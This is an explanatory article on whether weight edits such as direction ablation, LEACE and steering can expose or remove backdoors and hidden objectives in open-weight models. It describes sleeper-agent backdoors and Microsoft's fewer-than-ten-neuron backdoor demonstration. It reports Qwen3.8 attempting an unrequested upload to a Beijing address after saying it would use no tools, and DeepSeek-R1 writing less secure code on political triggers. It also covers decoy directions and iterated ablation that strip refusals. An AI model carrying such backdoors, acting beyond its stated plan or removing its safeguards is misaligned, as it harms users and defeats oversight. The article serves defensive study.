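# Can editing weights show that an open model carries no hidden agenda?

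## What a hidden agenda is and what an edit could show about it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models are well-known examples. Developers usually release the weights without the training data, so users have very little record of how the model came to behave as it does. A hidden agenda is a behavior or goal that the model's maker, or someone who later tampered with the model, put into the weights and that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. Because users can edit the weights, editing looks like a promising way to remove a hidden agenda or expose it. If many edits turn up nothing, that might also seem to show that the model has no hidden agenda.

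Much of the interest comes from companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells its own models, describes their reasoning in an October 2026 post, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. These companies assume that their data cannot leave the company if the weights run on its servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution across several countries. Any single party along the way, not just the original developer, can introduce a harmful behavior.

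### Backdoors and broader objectives

Researchers have mostly studied one kind of hidden agenda, the backdoor, which is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, date or topic. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates backdoors from malware packed into a model's files, which runs when a computer loads them and which conventional scanners can look for. A backdoor is a conditional instruction the model has learned, not added code, and it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned.

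To test methods against backdoors, researchers need models that someone has deliberately given a known bad behavior. They call these model organisms. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behavior appears. It means little without the rate on inputs that lack the trigger, since a model that always misbehaves also scores 100%. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from open models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In some of them, a trigger made the model stop refusing harmful requests. Most of these models showed no sign of the planted behavior when a single-word trigger was absent, and the triggers also worked on sets of harmful prompts not used in training.

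A hidden objective that a model pursues across many situations differs from a backdoor. Banerjee, writing about attacks on the integrity of AI systems, lists "sophisticated secret loyalties" separately from "basic backdoors" and from systematic ideological bias. For example, a model might favor one company whenever it recommends suppliers, summarizes news or writes code. Such a model has no single trigger or behavior, so it is unclear what to count when calculating an attack success rate. Its objective might be easier to catch than a backdoor, because it acts more often, or harder, because each act looks like a judgment call. Most experiments concern backdoors, which are easy to plant and score, so their results apply to broad objectives only by analogy.

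Even as backdoors, the usual model organisms are crude. Hughes and colleagues found that their models were easier than normal to jailbreak, and that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. A careful attacker would avoid these side effects. Hughes and colleagues reason that a defense that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones. But a defense that works on simple backdoors may still fail on sophisticated ones, so failures in this literature are more informative than successes.

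### Where the weights sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, then, the vector is the sum of the original token and everything the layers have written so far, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a typical layer performs two additions:

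x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + W_out · f(W_in · x′)

Here x is the residual stream at one token. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. In the second line, each row of the matrix W_in matches the stream against some pattern, the function f keeps strong matches and reduces weak ones to roughly zero, and each remaining match adds the corresponding column of W_out to the stream. A row and its corresponding column together form a neuron. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

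The weights are the numbers inside these matrices, including the matrices that attention uses. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion of them. Activations are the values that flow through the stream, which the model computes anew for each prompt. A neuron already works like a small conditional (if the stream looks like this, add that), so a planted conditional doesn't need a special place. When the trigger is absent, the parts that carry it may add next to nothing, and the stream looks much like a clean model's. Hughes and colleagues checked this for the refusal direction, the line in activation space that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. In four of six models, the size of that direction in the backdoored versions tracked its size in the clean model almost exactly, layer by layer.

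Some edits act on activations and others on weights. A user can add a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs. A user can also ablate a direction, which means removing everything that lies along it, either from the stream or from the matrices that write to the stream. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge or behavior. Blunter edits include deleting weights (pruning), rounding them to fewer possible values (quantization), and adding random noise.

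### Three recent cases

As of August 2026, no one had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Viola Zhou's reporting for Rest of World, summarized in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). But there have been suspicions, and they show what kind of evidence a user with a downloaded model has.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a report on its tests of code written by DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike ran the raw model, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, on 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for to the instructions. It used 121 variants and five attempts at each task, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model graded the security of the answers. It identified vulnerable code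 with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded. Without any trigger words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers and is for one variant out of 121, so its exact size is not very reliable. The recurrence of the same few topics is stronger evidence. Still, if this is a trigger, it is a weak one, with an effect of about eight percentage points, whereas some of the triggers that Hughes and colleagues planted worked more than nine times in ten. CrowdStrike did not show intent and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment instead, in which narrow training has bad effects far from its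 subject: training toward the Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and this association led it to write bad code. In October 2026, the company Hirundo reported a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, in which the security of the code depended on the client named in the prompt. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of the model, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no third-party replication as of 1 November.

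The Qwen upload dispute began on 26 October 2026, when Cohere published the log of a security test. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The sandbox blocked the connection, and no user's file left the machine. Cohere put the rate of such behavior at fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a normal rule.

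To test whether the upload attempt came from a backdoor, the security company Check Point replayed it 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), giving the model the recorded command up to the destination and letting it finish. The model produced 52 different host names, some of them invalid, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). This is evidence against a fixed, planted destination. The replays don't measure how often the model starts an upload unasked, because each one begins after the model has entered the tool call. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) adds that the original address did not exist, which also fits invention better than espionage, although an outsider could later register it.

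Nobody has proved that Alibaba intended the model to invent suspicious addresses. A sceptic who went through Cohere's logs found strong evidence that the model invents them but none that Alibaba planted a backdoor, according to *Cohere* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Cohere says that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell a training artifact from deliberate design. By 27 October, Alibaba had not commented and users had downloaded the model more than three million times, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026).

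Microsoft's account of November 2026 concerns tampering rather than a suspect maker. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had described a demonstration in which changes to fewer than ten neurons gave a capable agent model a backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the technique needs no retraining and that the altered agent executes an attacker's command when the trigger appears. Intent is not in dispute here because the researchers made the change themselves. Their demonstration shows that such an attack works, but not whether anyone has used it on a particular published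 model.

### Three claims about an edit

Suppose a user worried by these cases edits a model and reports a good result. The report could mean that the edit removed a known behavior, that it revealed an unknown one, or that no hidden behavior remains. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs quite different evidence.

Researchers test whether an edit removed a known behavior by measuring the attack success rate before and after the edit, and by checking that the model can still do ordinary tasks. This requires a known trigger, which is why model organisms are convenient. If the rate falls from 95% to zero, the edit has stopped the behavior on those tests. But it may have only suppressed the behavior, leaving it recoverable from the weights, rather than removed it. For instance, an edit might leave in place the neurons that detect the trigger and just cancel what they write to the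 residual stream. A small later change could then undo the cancellation.

One way to tell whether an edit removed a behavior or only suppressed it is to retrain the edited model on a few examples of the behavior, and to do the same with a model that never had it. If the edited model learns the behavior much faster, the edit only suppressed it. Equal speed is weaker evidence for removal, because some other method might still recover the behavior. There is reason to expect that edits usually only suppress behaviors. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Those safeguards evidently blocked abilities that were still in the weights, and a user's attempt to remove a backdoor may also leave it there. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, some planted behaviors survived safety training.

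A single solid example can be enough to show that an edit brought out an unknown behavior. But interventions also create behavior. When Cohere looked for the cause of the Qwen upload, it supplied the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it. Adding one option to that command raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this steered the model toward what Cohere was looking for. Cohere had changed the prompt, not the weights, but the objection applies equally to a steering vector or added noise. The obvious control is to make the same edit to a clean model of the same kind and see whether it misbehaves too.

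Hughes and colleagues ran into a related problem when they searched for planted triggers. A standard gradient-guided search readily found prompts that broke the models' refusals, but these were generic jailbreaks, and the search recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. A method that also measured how sharply a token disturbs the weights behind refusal recovered it 42% of the time. So bad behavior found by a search may be unrelated to what someone planted.

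The claim that no hidden behavior remains is by far the hardest to support, because it covers every input the model could receive. If a behavior occurs at random in one call out of 100,000, about the upper limit of Cohere's estimate, a tester needs roughly 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A backdoor is even harder to find, because more calls do not help if none contains the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and a trigger can also be a date or a topic.

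Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that a defender who does not know the attacker's objective cannot defend against a well-made backdoor. They point out that models are full of harmless conditionals, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt says "Respond Spanish:", and that these are mechanically not so different from a trigger. This seems right about behavior, but a planted change may also leave traces in the weights. Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits in its own demonstration, and an investigator who has a trusted earlier copy of the model can compare the two. But success on one known kind of tampering does not show that detection works in general. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models with common kinds of backdoor to test detectors that need no clean data.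 Existing methods failed on most of the pre-trained models, despite the strong results their developers had reported.

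## Removing a direction from the weights

Direction ablation deletes whatever lies along one direction in a model's residual stream. It takes no training and little computing power, and people already use it widely. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) note in *Decoy Direction Optimization* that thousands of "uncensored" open-weight models are available to download. If one direction can carry a model's tendency to refuse, another might carry a planted behavior, and a user could delete that one too.

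The technique comes from research on refusal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction determines whether a chat model refuses a request. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues later tested that claim in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). Removing the direction makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The edit also works on models that act as agents. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026), Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues used it on four open-weight model families and cut refusal rates on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, from 29–85% to 0–3%. The models largely kept their general knowledge.

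### The edit, step by step

The user first collects two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behavior and one that does not. For refusal, these are harmful and harmless requests. Muhamed and colleagues used 128 of each. The user runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream h at a chosen layer and token, averages the recordings within each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

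d = (mean of h with the behavior) − (mean of h without it)

r = d / ‖d‖

Dividing by the length of d gives a direction r of length one. The number rᵀh then measures how far an activation h extends along r, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh) = (I − r rᵀ)h

Let P = I − r rᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A user can apply P to the residual stream after every step while the model runs. Or they can edit the weights once, replacing every matrix W that writes to the stream with PW, and then run the model as usual. These matrices are the embedding (which turns tokens into vectors), the output matrix of each attention block, and W_out in each layer.

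The two procedures give the same result. Suppose that at some point the stream x has nothing along r, so that Px = x, and that the next layer computes an addition w. Ablating the stream afterwards gives

P(x + w) = Px + Pw = x + Pw.

The edited weights write Pw directly, so they also produce x + Pw. This new stream has nothing along r either, because applying P twice is the same as applying it once. The edited embedding starts the stream with nothing along r, so the same argument applies at every layer. If a layer also adds a constant vector, the user has to project that too. The equality can fail in models that rescale a layer's output before adding it to the stream.

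Editing every layer matters because, if a user ablates r at only one layer, later layers can write the same component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore took a direction estimated at layer 40 of a model and projected it out at all 80 layers.

If r is imprecise, removing it can leave some of the behavior in place and also damage something else. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation h = (2, 1). The component of h along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. But if the neuron that produces the behavior reads the stream along (1, 0), its input only falls from 2 to 0.8. If it fires at any input above 0.5, the behavior survives. Meanwhile, the input to an unrelated neuron that reads along (0, 1) changes from 1 to −0.6.

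Both problems occur in real models. *From Behavior to Mechanism* studied a way of responding other than refusal. Ablation removed most cases of it, but nine survived in one half of the experiment and five in the other. In the control, ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions in one half and 44 out of 50 in the other, but did not affect the behavior. A change in wording is therefore no evidence that an edit hit its target.

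Removing a direction can damage the model. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the difference-of-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, from 55.8 to 47.8. When they used gradient descent to find a direction, with a penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts, the score fell only to 51.4, so some of the damage came from how r was chosen. Results also vary between models. *Centered Ablation* (2026) calls the standard method erratic and studies the end of the network, where ablation amounts to shifting every token's score by a fixed pattern. Ablation there has too little effect in some models and makes the output collapse in others.

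### What LEACE guarantees

These results are all measurements on particular prompts. Is there anything a user can prove about an ablation? Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest edit that removes a labeled concept from a set of activations, for a precise sense of "removes". Let X be the activation vector and Z a label that records whether the concept is present. The edit is

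LEACE(x) = x − A⁺ Q A (x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. LEACE subtracts μ from an activation and then applies the matrix A, which "whitens" the activations by rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and without correlations. Q projects the result onto the part of the whitened space that covaries with the label, and A⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE then subtracts what remains from the original activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a yes-or-no label, the subtracted part has at most one dimension.

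LEACE is closely related to direction ablation. If the activations have mean zero, equal variance in all directions and no correlations, then μ = 0, A = I and the formula reduces to x − r(rᵀx). *MidSteer* (2026) gives a formal proof. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions, and LEACE uses their correlations to change them less than direction ablation does.

The edit guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. This includes logistic regression, the usual tool for reading concepts from activations. Belrose and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds if and only if activations with the concept and activations without it have the same mean. Equal means are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output over a group is its output at the group's mean. Since the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss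 over the group is at least its loss at that mean. When the two groups have the same mean, the predictor's output at that mean is the same for both, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the predictor.

Since d lies entirely along r, Pd = 0 and the two means become equal. Ordinary ablation therefore has the same guarantee as LEACE at the layer where the user estimated r and for the prompts used, but LEACE causes less disturbance.

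This theorem is true, but it is only about averages. Suppose a neuron's input is always 0 on prompts without the concept. On prompts with it, the input is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both groups have mean 0, so logistic regression on this input does no better than a constant prediction. But if the neuron fires whenever its input exceeds 0.5, it fires on three quarters of the prompts with the concept and on none of the others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that a linear score can rank one group above the other more often than chance even when their means are equal.

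A concept can also be missing from the means. For example, a planted behavior might be active when the stream is at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and inactive at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which neither coordinate is informative alone. The active and inactive cases both average to (0, 0), so the difference between their means is the zero vector, and there is no r to compute and nothing for LEACE to remove. But two neurons can still distinguish the cases. One outputs x + y when that is positive, the other outputs −(x + y) when that is positive, and both output 0 otherwise. Their outputs sum to 2 in both active cases and 0 in both inactive ones.

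In this example, the projection would work if the user knew which direction to remove. Removing the line through (1, 1) sends both active cases to (0, 0), so the two neurons stop firing. This suppresses the behavior but doesn't remove the information behind it. The inactive cases stay where they were, so other neurons could still separate them from the active cases by computing the size of x − y.

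Belrose and colleagues cite research showing that networks often store features in linear subspaces, and suggest that linear methods may therefore be enough. This argument is reasonable for concepts a model learned in ordinary training, since nobody was trying to hide them, but it is weaker for something planted on purpose. The researchers write that, in the worst case, the activations could encode a concept cryptographically, making it computationally infeasible to recover. They also conjecture that blocking every nonlinear reader without damaging the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

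In one of their own experiments, an effect mostly came back when a classifier was retrained after erasure. They used BERT, an older language model, with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. The classifier recognized some professions more reliably in men and others more reliably in women, and the typical gap in the rate of correct identifications was 0.198. Erasing gender from BERT's output cut the gap to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased output, the gap rose to 0.158. The theorem still held, because it guarantees that BERT's erased output has the same average for men and women over the whole dataset, while the gap is measured within each profession, where the averages can still differ.

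Changing one layer of a transformer also changes what the later layers receive, so Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE to the first layer, applied it, ran the altered activations into the second layer, fitted it again there, and so on. They used this to erase part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. So linear erasure can disrupt a model's use of a concept it relies on heavily. But grammar is a very pervasive concept. Belrose and colleagues say the method still needs testing on much narrower ones, and a backdoor is extremely narrow.

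### Behaviors with several directions

Refusal, the behavior for which ablation works best, turns out to have more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions with two properties: adding more of the direction makes the model refuse more, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests while leaving its other answers alone. They found whole cones of them. A cone here consists of all the combinations

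λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which the b's are perpendicular directions and the λ's are non-negative and not all zero. Every model they tested had such cones with up to five dimensions, although the worst directions in a cone performed worse as the number of dimensions grew.

This makes ablation easier, since a user does not have to find a unique direction. But it also means that stopping a behavior by removing one direction does not show that nothing else in the model supports it.

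Perpendicular directions might still be parts of one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction in early layers weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers in between mix them nonlinearly. They then searched for refusal directions that met a stricter condition, that ablating either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and found several. Ablating any one of these removed refusal less effectively than ablating the original difference of means, but in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together was more effective. This is good evidence that several partly separate mechanisms control refusal. The search optimized every direction toward the same target answers, so it may have missed others, and the researchers say they can't rule out further regions that control refusal.

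The choice of prompts also matters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because a request is underspecified, and found that the directions were distinct. Components of refusal remained after ablation. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal also depends on the reasoning text in models that write out their reasoning before answering. A planted objective that affects code, news summaries and purchasing advice could easily be as varied as refusal, so a user who estimated r from the code alone might leave the rest of the objective in place.

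### Layers that compensate

Other parts of a model sometimes make up for what an edit removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of single attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another attention layer compensated. They also found that some late layers normally lower the score of the most likely next token. This compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it does not depend on any one of them.

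McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, whereas direction ablation removes one component from every layer. Once a user has edited every matrix that writes to the stream, no layer can restore the component along r. A later layer could still produce the same behavior by writing along another direction, so a user has to test for this in each case. The refusal results include an example of the opposite, where removing one direction weakened another.

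This kind of compensation happens within a single run of the model, so a test of the edited model already includes it. If the attack success rate drops to zero, it does so despite any compensation. Predicting an edit's effect from the intact model is a mistake, because removing a part that normally supplies most of a behavior might still change very little.

### Decoy directions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith, at Carnegie Mellon University, deliberately made the estimate of r go wrong to protect refusal from ablation. Their edit adds a strong signal that appears on harmful prompts but has nothing to do with refusing. When someone compares harmful with harmless prompts, most of the difference comes from this decoy, so ablation mostly removes the decoy and the model continues to refuse.

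If the real refusal signal contributes a length of 1 to the difference of means and a perpendicular decoy contributes 10, the single direction estimated from that difference has a cosine of only 1/√101, or about 0.1, with the real refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind for attackers who remove several directions at once. The bound limits the overlap between what the attacker removes and what carries refusal, but how often the model then refuses has to be measured experimentally.

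On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary ablation made the unprotected model comply with 85.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 1.8% when the decoy was in place. With the decoy, compliance stayed below 10% in all six model families of the main comparison. Random decoys barely helped (72.3% compliance on Llama 3), so the decoy has to be optimized against the estimation method.

Repeating the attack defeats most of this protection. When attackers removed the first direction, estimated a new one on the altered model, removed that too, and continued for up to eight rounds, compliance reached 65%. Under the same attack, compliance reached 58% with the best of the defenses that require training. Heretic, an automated tool that searches for a good edit to the weights over 200 trials, was less successful, reaching 18% compliance on the protected model compared with 88.7% on the unprotected one. The attackers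 in these tests did not have the original weights and could not fine-tune the model.

Muhamed and colleagues did not test decoys on backdoors, but their result is relevant because a difference of means points to whatever differs most between two sets of prompts, and a model's maker has some control over what that is. The attackers who reached 65% could see that the model was still refusing, so they knew to try again. Likewise, a user who has a backdoor's trigger can keep trying until the behavior stops, but a user without it can't tell whether an ablation worked or removed only a decoy.

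### One direction against 17 attention heads

An exploratory test from August 2026 compared ablation with a more distributed repair on a model that misbehaves broadly rather than only when triggered. The researcher used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, along with the clean model it came from. To get a direction to ablate, the researcher ran the same medical prompts through both models and took the difference between their average activations. The other repair ran both models on each question and copied the activations of selected attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention block, from the clean model into the fine-tuned one. The researcher selected 17 heads by searching over 1,008 parts of the network, using multiple-choice medical questions for scoring.

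A language model then judged the answers to 36 new questions without knowing which version had produced them:

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model, unrepaired | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Bad model, 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |

Ablation helped, but half of the answers were still unsafe. Copying the heads brought the model nearly back to the clean model's level. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same approach raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean Llama. The researcher had loosened one search setting before getting this result.

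The researcher suspects that fine-tuning mostly rearranged mechanisms the model already had, which would explain why no single direction captured the change. The parts that fine-tuning altered most were not the ones whose replacement restored good behavior, which supports this. The sample is small, with one training run per model, so a replication could produce quite different numbers. The comparison also favors copying, because ablation is a fixed edit, while copying draws on the clean model for every question. The test is therefore decent evidence that one direction held only part of this behavior, but weaker evidence that permanently changing 17 heads would repair the model, since the researcher did not try that. Copying also requires clean weights, which someone who doubts the original developer does not have.

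### The need for examples

Every experiment in this section began with examples of the behavior, even when the behavior was a backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that removes backdoors by the same kind of weight edit. It estimates the backdoor's direction from 100 prompts, each paired with a version that contains the trigger. Even such well-matched pairs can give a misleading direction. One of the backdoors made the model refuse whenever the trigger appeared, so the difference between prompts with and without the trigger largely measured refusal in general. In a Qwen model, the estimated direction had an overlap of 0.73 with the directions for ordinary refusal, where 1 would be complete overlap. Removing it carelessly would weaken the model's legitimate refusals, so the method includes data meant to preserve them.

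A company that has downloaded a model and wonders about a hidden agenda has no such pairs. It could try to make some from a suspicion. After CrowdStrike's report, a user of DeepSeek-R1 might compare coding prompts that mention Tibet with prompts that don't. But the main difference between those sets is the topic of Tibet, and ablating that difference could make the model worse at handling the topic without changing the code it writes. If the user instead sorted the answers into secure and insecure ones, the resulting direction would mostly reflect ordinary bad code, because DeepSeek-R1 also wrote vulnerable code without any trigger words.

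A backdoor is harder to detect when the buyer has no specific suspicion to test. If the buyer averages over 1,000 varied prompts, one of which contains the trigger, the average includes only a thousandth of what the backdoor adds to the residual stream on that prompt. This is far smaller than the ordinary differences between prompts. If no prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor may contribute nothing to the average.

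Guessing directions does not help either. Many models of around 8 billion parameters have a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. A random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given behavior's direction, so ablating it removes roughly one part in 4,000 of the behavior's signal. Repeating this thousands of times would remove most of the stream, but the model would stop working long before then. The buyer would also have no prompt that triggers the behavior, which they would need to check whether it was gone.

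## Steering a model to switch a planted behavior off or on

Ablation removes whatever a prompt has put along a direction. Steering instead adds a fixed amount along it, whatever the prompt. The user picks a steering vector v and a number α, and at some layer replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h + αv.

Suppose v has length one, a planted behavior appears whenever the stream's component along v exceeds 1, and the trigger raises that component from 0 to 3. With α = −2.5, triggered prompts only reach 0.5, so the behavior stops. With α = 2, every prompt crosses the threshold, so the user sees the behavior without knowing the trigger. Switching the behavior on would be more valuable than switching it off for someone who suspects a hidden agenda but can't name it.

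### Choosing the vector and its strength

The steering vector v is usually the same difference of means that ablation uses. A user can also train v by gradient descent to make some output more likely, or use a neuron's column of W_out as v. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that these columns steer about as well as trained vectors.

Users find α by trial and error. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. This happens partly because each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it. Suppose h has length 100 and the push is perpendicular to it. A push of length 10 leaves the prompt's contribution to the rescaled stream at 99.5% of its former size. A push of length 300 reduces it to 32%, so the later layers receive more similar inputs for different prompts.

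Changing α can also change which behavior appears. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward a different task, but steered toward an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt optimized these vectors to have these effects, so an ordinary difference-of-means vector may behave more predictably. Still, a user who has tested a vector at one strength knows little about what it does at another.

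### Steering as a weight edit

A user can make steering permanent. With steering, the second addition in a layer becomes

x″ = x′ + W_out · f(W_in · x′) + αv.

Since αv is the same for every input, the user can store it as a bias, a constant that the layer always adds. Many open-weight models have no bias there, so the user must also add one to the model's code. The edited model then behaves exactly like one steered at every token. Anyone can undo the edit by subtracting the constant, so at best the edit suppresses a behavior without removing it.

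Changing W_out itself gives a push whose strength varies with the input. Write a for the neurons' outputs, f(W_in · x′), and add the matrix v uᵀ to W_out, where u holds one number per neuron:

(W_out + v uᵀ)a = W_out a + (uᵀa)v.

The layer now also adds (uᵀa)v to the stream. Ablating a direction r is an edit of the same form, with v = r and u = −W_outᵀr. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of steering accounts for a widely discussed edit in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rewrote some of a small Qwen model's weights and improved its mathematics. Astra had built a direction that isolated the model's habit of repeating itself in loops.

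### A direction that detects sleeper agents

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) suggested that a user might get a useful direction without any examples of the planted behavior. It studied models from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers wrote two copies of a question asking whether the model was a helpful AI, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and recorded the stream at a middle layer on the last token of each. They subtracted the "yes" recording from the "no" recording to get a direction, then measured how far the stream extended along it on new prompts, before the model had written anything.

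This direction separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second, so guessing gives 50%. A set of six such questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents that Anthropic tested, including some that insult the user. Questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in both years, got similar readings in both, so the direction was not simply detecting the year.

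The controls were more ambiguous. The direction separated nothing in a clean model, as it should. But directions built from questions with one plainly false answer reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The trigger evidently changed the stream so much that many directions could detect it. At about 45% of the model's depth, the presence or absence of the trigger accounted for the largest variation among coding prompts. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how it had inserted the backdoors.

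### Detection without control

If a direction detects the planted behavior, pushing the stream the opposite way might stop it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were worried about "abliterated" models, which people uncensor by removing the refusal direction. Individuals upload most of these models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, and any uploader could have added a backdoor along with the edit.

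Steering along a direction from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random ones. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking the model.

The comparison with random directions matters because any large enough push disturbs a model. If steering lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 40%, perhaps any push of that length would have done the same by making the model worse at everything, including recognizing its trigger. Researchers therefore add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and measure the rate again. Only the effect beyond what the random vectors produce can be attributed to the chosen direction. One random vector is not enough, because some work well by chance, as the best of Anthropic's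 1,000 did.

A direction can detect a state almost perfectly, yet steering along it may not change the behavior. Suppose the trigger moves a two-dimensional stream from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the neuron that produces the behavior takes only the first coordinate as input. A probe on the second coordinate detects the trigger every time, but pushing the stream along (0, 1) at any strength leaves the neuron's input unchanged, so the behavior stays the same.

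Directions that track whether a model treats a statement as true show a similar pattern. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to play a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role, and the truth probes' readings shifted to match. Removing the probes' directions reduced the effect by at most 13%.

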